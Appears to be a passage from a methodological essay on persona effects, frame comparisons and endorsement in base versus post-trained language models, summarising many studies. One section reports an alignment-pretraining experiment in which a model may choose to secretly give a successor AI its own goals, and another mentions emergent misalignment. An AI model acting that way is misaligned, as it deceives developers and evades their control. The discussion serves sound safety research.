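The base models matched people's answers more closely than their post-trained partners did, in every condition and on both measures. But by total variation distance, they were barely better than an even split, beating it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the ones people gave.

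The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their human size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also ranked the distances between groups more as humans did. Across the 15 pairs of groups, the rank correlation between model and human distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained ones.

The gap may shrink because a single line of self-description only partly narrows down the speaker. If "I am a Democrat" puts 70% of the model's weight on Democrats and 30% on the general public, and "I am a Republican" does the same for Republicans, the gap between the two sets of answers will be 70% of its real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test this explanation.

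The 70% is also approximate. Two samples of 80 answers from the same evenly split population would differ by about 0.11 in total variation distance by chance. This noise inflates the measured differences between groups, so the real compression may be stronger. But mistakes in sorting the answers blur the groups together, which would make the compression look stronger than it is.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-trained models exaggerate because the model is playing an assistant who is playing a Democrat, which leaves less room for variety. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all output less varied. The post-trained models' answers shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases with one another as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers set a high sampling temperature to encourage variety. The two kinds of model also received different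 prompts, so some of the contrast may come from the prompts rather than the training.

When the researchers asked for a group's answers as percentages, the post-trained models generally did better. The 32-billion-parameter one had a Wasserstein distance of 0.347, compared with 0.460 for its base model, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.267. A model can therefore estimate a group's opinions quite well and still imitate its members poorly.

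### A persona effect in log odds

Zhou and colleagues, whose multipliers for persona effects came up in the discussion of frames that flatten preferences, published the most detailed study of persona shifts in September 2026. They define the effect of a persona as a difference between two margins for the same question:

persona effect = margin of A over B with persona 1 − margin of A over B with persona 2

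This is a frame shift in which the two frames describe different people, such as someone who enjoys risk and someone who avoids it.

The study covers 57 attributes, such as age, gender, religion, values and daily habits, which the prompts express through 287 statements. Each prompt contains four example questions with their answers, a short statement about the persona, a situation and a choice between A and B. The choice is between opinions, decisions or judgements about other people. Zhou and colleagues tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

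The researchers first tested whether a simple rule relates the effects before and after training. They fitted multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. A single multiplier for all attributes typically explained 64% to 79% of the effects, measured by their squared size. Allowing a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question improved this by up to 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant gain in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, for example, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

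These predictions start from the base model's own effect on each new question. They show that post-training changes persona effects in a fairly regular way, but not that anyone could predict a model's persona effects without measuring them first.

The patterns didn't transfer well between models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair of models and applied them to another, allowing for a difference in overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. A more flexible version did no worse than the single multiplier, but it wasn't significantly better.

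Changing the wording of the prompt caused similar problems. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording worked clearly better than the old ones. The correlations between the old and new multipliers were 0.97 to 0.99, but mainly because both sets had a high average. With that average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the example questions in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern still helped in four of the six pairs.

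Zhou and colleagues found that, in base models, a trait added to a full profile of a person had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. The exact figures are uncertain because effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation. Still, a tester who adds a rich backstory to make a cashier more convincing may leave the word "cashier" with almost no influence.

Finally, they compared the models' answers with real survey answers from Santurkar and colleagues' data. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas matched the human answers less closely. In the worst case, it gave people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability the other version did. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of responsiveness from that of post-training.

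Most of this poor fit came from overconfidence, and adjusting each model's temperature to suit the human data nearly removed it. But adjusting the temperature can't correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups. Base models got the direction of such differences right only 54% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

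This seems to conflict with Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models capture well how groups relate. But that study's correlations used distances, which ignore direction. A model could put Democrats and Republicans the right distance apart and still put them on the wrong sides of some questions. The study's survey was also about economics, where party matters a lot, while Zhou and colleagues' comparisons included age and sex.

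### Stereotypes and the format of the prompt

The form of a persona prompt can affect how stereotyped the answers are. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of prompt across 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. The prompts assigned a role directly ("You are"), described someone in the third person ("Think of") or used an interview. They indicated the person's group with a name such as Ms. Garcia, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", or a list of categories.

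When the models described themselves in these roles, words like "resilience" and "strength" were typical of Black personas, and "heritage" was typical of several non-White groups. Names and interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models. When the persona was Hispanic, an explicit label also led some models to answer an English prompt in another language. The interview format mostly prevented this.

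On survey questions, the format made less difference. In OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched people best, the interview format reduced the average distance between its answers and people's from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group, but had no effect when the prompt used names. Two larger models did worse than random guessing. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases.

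All five models were instruction-tuned, so Lutz and colleagues' results don't show that interviews reduce stereotypes in base models. The interview is still a sensible format for base models because it gives them a natural text to continue.

Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a demographic profile to instruction-tuned models tended to bring their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, particularly for offensiveness. They did not find this imbalance in base models.

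One of their examples shows a large but inaccurate shift. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws. It put 52% of its probability on the second most offensive rating when given no persona, and 84% on "not offensive at all" when answering as a woman. Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Four people can't represent a group, but their ratings were much more varied than the model's answers as a woman.

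Detailed personas may not help predict individual people's answers either. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models up to eight facts about each of more than 2,300 real US respondents. The share of answers that matched the respondent's went from 37.0% to 36.6% in one model and from 39.1% to 39.8% in the other. Neither change was statistically significant.

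### Interpreting a persona shift in an endorsement test

Suppose a tester changes the speaker from a shop manager to a cashier, and the margin for "the customer is always right" falls by only 0.2. Base models tend to compress differences between groups, so managers and cashiers may disagree much more than this in the training text. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the preference hardly depends on the speaker. A long backstory could shrink the shift even further.

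The tester can check for compression with questions on which surveys have already measured how the two groups differ:

response ratio = persona effect in the model / difference between the groups' log odds in the survey

For example, if 70% of managers and 40% of cashiers agree with some statement, their log odds are 0.85 and −0.41, which is a difference of 1.25. If the model's margin changes by only 0.4 on that statement, the ratio is 0.32. At that rate, the shift of 0.2 on the slogan would correspond to a difference of about 0.6 between real managers and cashiers, as if 57% of one group and 43% of the other agreed with it. (All these figures are invented.)

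This correction is rough. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the ratio could change with the model, the attribute and the wording, so the tester should measure it on several questions, using the same prompts as the real test. If the model often gets the direction of known differences wrong, no ratio can correct the result.

A larger shift isn't always better evidence. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model is exaggerating, as the post-trained models did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study. A cashier who rejects the slogan with near certainty may be a stock character from customers' anecdotes. Such a character still matters for research on what post-training might draw on, as a novel's villain does, but the tester shouldn't describe its opinion as the view of cashiers.

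Even a ratio of 1 would mainly show that the model has learned how two groups answer a survey. It wouldn't show which group the model writes like when the prompt names nobody, or whether it favours the slogan in other roles. A poor match with a survey doesn't rule out a disposition either, since a model could have a stable preference that no human group shares. There are also no human respondents to compare with the AI assistant, the persona developers care about most.

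Surveys also record what people tell a pollster, which can differ from what they do. Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that training text has the same limitation, because it contains people's accounts of their actions and intentions but not the actions themselves. They recommend asking a persona what they have just done rather than what they would do. In the earlier test, this would mean asking the baker whether they refunded a half-eaten cake that a customer had already brought back.

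## What a frame comparison can establish about endorsement

A frame comparison ends in a number, the difference in differences D, and it takes an argument to get from that number to a claim about endorsement. When the tester scores the words of the claim itself, the argument has four premises:

1. The speaker in the assertive frame is more committed to the item than the writer of the descriptive frame is.
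2. The model responds to that difference in commitment.
3. Nothing else about the change of frame affects the test pairs more than the control pairs.
4. When the frame becomes assertive, the preference margin rises more on the test pairs than on the control pairs.

If all four hold, the model's preference for the item depends partly on a speaker endorsing it. The tester measures the rise in the margins but has to assume the rest, and some of these assumptions are safer than others.

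### How safe the assumptions are

Raters can judge whether one frame carries more commitment than another, as they can judge paraphrases, because this is a question about English. They should rate every item in both frames, since one frame can suggest different attitudes to different items. "People commonly say that practice makes perfect" sounds like agreement, while "people commonly say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck" sounds more sceptical. Before looking at any margins, the tester should drop any item for which raters hear almost no difference between the frames.

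The manipulation check tests whether the model responds to commitment, but it uses different items from those used to measure D. If the model passes, a D near zero is more informative but still not conclusive.

The hardest assumption to defend is that nothing else differs. Control pairs, paraphrases and placebo frames address the alternatives that the tester has thought of, but they can all miss a difference that affects only the test items. For example, people print slogans on mugs without "people say" in front of them. To check whether this affects the result, the tester can express the same opinion in words that nobody prints on mugs, such as "in a dispute, a shop should side with the **buyer**" against "the **cashier**". If D stays positive across several rewordings, where the slogan is printed no longer explains it. If D disappears, the original result probably depended on the slogan's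 wording.

A weak frame or too few items can produce a D near zero even when the model does endorse the claims, so a positive D is better evidence for endorsement than a D near zero is against it. A positive D shows only that commitment plays some part, not how large a part, because the size of D depends on the frames and the scale.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table gives the main patterns a tester might see after subtracting the shift on control pairs.

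| Pattern in the test margins | If only prevalence matters | If endorsement matters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all frames | Expected, if the wording is equally familiar after each frame | Possible, if all the speakers agree, including the people in the report |
| Larger under assertion | Unexpected, unless the wording usually appears without "people say" | Expected, if the speaker favours the item |
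| Larger under description | Expected for a well-known saying | Possible, if the speaker rejects what people say |
| Reverses with the speaker | Unexpected, because the scored words are the same for both speakers | Expected, if the speakers disagree |
| Present only for an AI speaker | Unexpected, unless the wording occurs mostly near mentions of AI | Expected, if the model has learned that AI characters favour the item |

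A frame comparison is most informative when the model's preference reverses between frames, because the scored words and their overall frequency stay the same. A reversal also rules out that the model favours one side whoever is speaking. Equal margins across frames are the least informative result.

If the preference appears only for an AI speaker, the tester needs extra controls. A prompt containing "I am an AI" makes words such as "shutdown" more likely regardless of the speaker's attitude to being shut down, so the control pairs should include neutral statements about computers. The tester should also try several AI speakers, such as a helpful assistant and a murderous robot in a film. A preference that holds only for the assistant belongs to that persona, but one that holds for both may just reflect a common way of writing about machines.

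### Is a speaker's preference just another frequency?

A critic could accept all four premises and still deny that the result is about endorsement. On this view, a base model has only learned to predict text, and it favours "always right" when a shop manager is speaking because text by or about shop managers tended to continue that way. The tester wanted to separate frequency from endorsement, but the test still measures frequency, now within text associated with one kind of speaker.

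To assess the objection, suppose two bodies of text each contain 1,000 sentences that begin "the customer is". In both, 700 end with "always right" and 300 with "often wrong".

| Who is writing | First corpus (right / wrong) | Second corpus (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers giving their own view | 140 / 60 | 190 / 10 |
| Cashiers giving their own view | 140 / 60 | 20 / 180 |
| Writers reporting what people say | 420 / 180 | 490 / 110 |
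| Total | 700 / 300 | 700 / 300 |

A model that reproduced these counts would have a margin of 0.85 for "always right" in both corpora if the prompt named no speaker. Naming the speaker would leave the margin at 0.85 in the first corpus but change it to 2.94 for a manager and −2.20 for a cashier in the second.

Every number in the table is a count, as the critic says, but the tester uses "prevalence" to mean the total at the bottom, and a frame comparison can distinguish two corpora with the same total. It measures how often speakers of a certain kind assert the item when they speak for themselves. Under the behavioural definition, that may be all "endorsement" means here. Similarly, a sociologist who wanted to know whether shop managers endorse the slogan would ask how many of them assert it sincerely, and nobody would object that the answer was merely a frequency.

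A critic could object that a model might pass the test by storing a list of sentences for each kind of speaker, without endorsing anything. Some recent experiments suggest that models learn more than such lists. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on 8,000 short stories, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the animals. Each habit appeared in 2,000 stories, so neither was more frequent overall.

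After training on the stories, the chat model Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers also trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories and used sample dialogues to prompt it to continue as a helpful or a dismissive speaker. Each speaker tended to show the habit of the characters it resembled. This is direct evidence that a base model can learn a behaviour as belonging to a kind of speaker and extend it to similar speakers.

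Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. The experiment excluded any story that stated the preference outright. Afterward, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. It can't have learned this preference from how often characters said "I dislike spreadsheets", because they never said it.

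Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a stricter test. Like Chalmers, they start from an interpretivist view of belief and ask how well an attributed belief predicts a model's actions. For each of 500 cases in three settings, such as whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, they gave models 16 differently worded prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

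A tester could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to speakers. The tester would use a manager's verdicts on several claims about customers to infer one number for how far the manager sides with customers, then use that number to predict whether the manager refunds the half-eaten cake. If the number predicts many differently worded responses, saying that the manager endorses the slogan explains more than a list of sentences does. The tester would have to rewrite the prompts as text for a base model to continue, because the original prompts depend on the model following instructions.

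This reply to the critic has significant limits. Like Stella, the teacher who taught evolution without believing in it, managers may assert the slogan without agreeing with it, and the model learns only what they assert. If most cashiers have no opinion on the slogan, their margin comes from the few who write about it. A frame comparison alone also can't distinguish a stored list from a more general disposition, which would require tests with new wordings, consequences and choices. Nor can it show that the model itself is committed to anything, or that post-training would draw on the speaker in question.

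### When more text changes what a speaker chooses

Prevalence can cause endorsement, so the two need not be rival explanations. If a model learns from text what speakers endorse, then adding text should change what they endorse. The alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues is the clearest example. Each of their questions describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would serve many goals that an AI system's developers wouldn't want it to have. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", and Tice and colleagues averaged the results over four layouts and both answer orders.

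The table shows how often each of the researchers' base models chose the bad action, including the two compared earlier. The researchers generated documents for some of the questions and held out the rest.

| Change to the training text | Questions with documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
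| About 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Badly behaved AI, added only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AI, added only at the very end | 1% | 1% |

Mere exposure to the subject doesn't explain these results. The good and bad documents covered the same scenarios in nearly equal numbers, and also discussed why the AI rejected the other option. If familiarity with the scenarios were all that mattered, both sets should have had much the same effect. Instead, the choices moved in opposite directions, towards whatever the AI in the documents had done. (Each set presumably describes the chosen action in more detail, so familiar wording could still account for part of the difference.)

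Changing how often AI characters behave well in the training text led the model to predict better behaviour from an AI speaker, so prevalence affected named-speaker endorsement. The two explanations differ only in how far the effect extends. Familiarity is a reasonable explanation if the good action has become more likely for any speaker, but if the change is much larger for AI speakers, the model has connected the behaviour with them.

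Tice and colleagues came closest to testing another speaker. Late in training, they added 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was an invented marker. When they then told the model that it was this character, it chose the bad action less often than the unaltered model did. They treat this as some evidence that training can shape personas other than an AI assistant. However, they had also removed most text about AI from this model's training data. That removal alone lowered the AI assistant's rate of bad actions from 45% to 31%, so the comparison with the unaltered model doesn't isolate the effect of the stories.

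To find out how far the main effect extends, a tester would have to give other speakers the same choices, in both the altered and the unaltered model.

| Who chooses | Example | What a similar change here would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| An AI villain | The scheming computer in a novel designs its successor | The documents changed AI characters in general |
| A human in the same position | A charity's retiring director trains a successor | The documents changed how anyone chooses between duty and self-interest |
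| Nobody in particular | "The better of the two plans is" | The good option has become more likely as an unnamed writer's judgement |
| People talking about AI | "People often say that an AI designing its successor would" | The model has learned a new reputation for AI, or the wording has become familiar |

The AI's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. Suppose the director's rate fell from 30% to 20% (an invented result). In log odds, these are falls of about 2.1 and 0.5, so roughly a quarter of the AI's change would also have appeared with a human speaker.

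Other training experiments suggest that some spillover of this kind is likely. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained instruction-tuned models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that all came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable. For three of the models, they presented the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in the model's thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. They then gave the models a questionnaire with kinds of question absent from the training, and measured how much more often the models chose answers that expressed the belief.

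| Presentation in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own replies | +22.0 points | +19.2 | +18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | +16.5 | +15.6 | +15.4 |
| Own thought record | +13.8 | +12.8 | +11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | +11.2 | +11.6 | +11.6 |

The sentences were equally common in all four conditions, so their prevalence can't explain why the effect differed. But the worksheet still produced more than half of the effect, and the model's judgements about itself, Sam and a third person who never appeared in training changed by similar amounts, differing by at most 2.4 points. What the model learned therefore depended only partly on the speaker. Sam's thoughts had more effect than the model's own thought record, so first-person framing didn't always have more effect than third-person framing. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger effect of the model's own replies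 to the model producing the reactions as replies, not to the word "I".

The effects also went beyond the wording of the reactions. When asked factual questions that both groups could answer, models trained to express incapability said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The phrase appeared in only four of the 343 replies used to train the models to express incapability.

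Other studies disagree about how much the speaker in the training text matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short reflections on ordinary web documents, written in the first person as the desired persona. When the reflections were in the third person instead, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to an untreated model on a test of the persona's values. Tice and colleagues' documents had a large effect, though many were news articles and textbook chapters that described AI systems from the outside. Those documents described an AI acting in the tested situations, which may be why they didn't need to be in its own voice.

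*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in training documents had little effect on whether a model adopted a false claim. Direct repetition of the claim and consistency between documents mattered more. Factual claims may therefore spread across speakers more easily than habits and preferences do.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that this spread may depend partly on how closely the model's writing in a role resembles its default writing. The researchers first trained a model to write more like its default in a particular role, then trained a new behaviour in that role. In all nine conditions tested, the behaviour spread more broadly beyond the role than it did without the first step. If the same holds for pretraining documents, their effect would depend partly on how closely the AI in them resembles the model's default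 speaker.

### Whether internal truth scores follow the speaker

A frame comparison measures only what a speaker would say. Some researchers have tried to check whether anything inside the model also changes, using truth probes. These are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied such probes to models playing historical people. For example, a model playing Darwin might accept that light waves travel through an invisible aether, an idea physicists have since abandoned.

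One study compared false claims that a character would have believed with other false claims on the same topics. It used a scale on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, yet the character's false beliefs still scored close to other false statements. They scored somewhat higher than false claims the character would have rejected, so the role had a small effect.

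Fine-tuning had varied results. The table compares three methods: training on 300 in-character answers, the more intensive Open Character Training, and training on bad medical advice. The last produces emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends a false claim when challenged | Reasons from it later |
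|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its rise in truth score is for a different set of false claims, namely denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible.

If a tester compared Darwin and a modern physicist as speakers in a model like this, the margin for the aether would probably shift a lot. That would be a real difference in named-speaker endorsement, but the internal truth score would barely change. Probes can therefore show a kind of depth of endorsement that frame comparisons miss. The behavioural tests can also detect some of it, since a character who drops a claim as soon as someone objects is less committed than one who defends it.

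Not every study finds that role-play leaves truth scores unchanged. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed written conversations to a model, including one in which it came to describe itself as a god. Its scores for general questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about the conversation's subject reversed, so that true answers scored as false. A long conversation may change truth scores even when a character description doesn't, so the length of a frame could matter as much as its wording.

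These results may not apply to base models. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only post-trained models, which have a default character whose knowledge could persist while the model plays a role. A base model may have no such character, in which case it is unclear whose view of the truth a stable score would represent. The researchers also acknowledge that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. If a probe tracked likelihood, it would have the same problem as the preference margin. They also trained the probes on factual statements, so a score for "staff should give way" might mean very little.

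### What evidence from outside the prompt adds

Counting what the training text says can show where a preference might have come from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of open models. They sampled documents from each training set, used a language model to label whether each supported or opposed eight policies, and scored each policy:

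stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing)

The models were then asked about 239 political statements, each in 72 versions. Their stances correlated with those in the training text at 0.88 across the eight policies, and most of the base models already showed this relationship.

This method is closer to measuring endorsement than counting a phrase is, because a document that quotes a policy to attack it should count as opposing it. But it combines all authors, so it would give the same score to a corpus in which everyone mildly favours a policy and one in which two groups disagree fiercely. A frame comparison can detect that difference. The correlation also rests on only eight policies, and the different training sets had very similar stances, so it can't show that the text caused the models' answers.

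Training interventions can show causation because the researchers choose what text to add. But each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and researchers who test only one speaker's answers can't tell whether other speakers' answers changed too. A frame comparison takes much less compute and works on any base model whose probabilities the tester can read, even if its training data is secret, but it can't show where a preference came from. Probes require access to the model's activations. They are most useful after a frame comparison has found a difference between speakers, for testing whether that difference also appears in the model's internal representations.

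OLMo 3 would suit a test that combines document counts with speaker frames, since its base version and training text are both public. A researcher could label documents about a policy by stance and by the kind of person writing. If the margin for each kind of speaker followed the counts for that kind, the model would have learned who endorses what. If the margins for all speakers followed the total counts instead, it would have learned mainly what people write most often.
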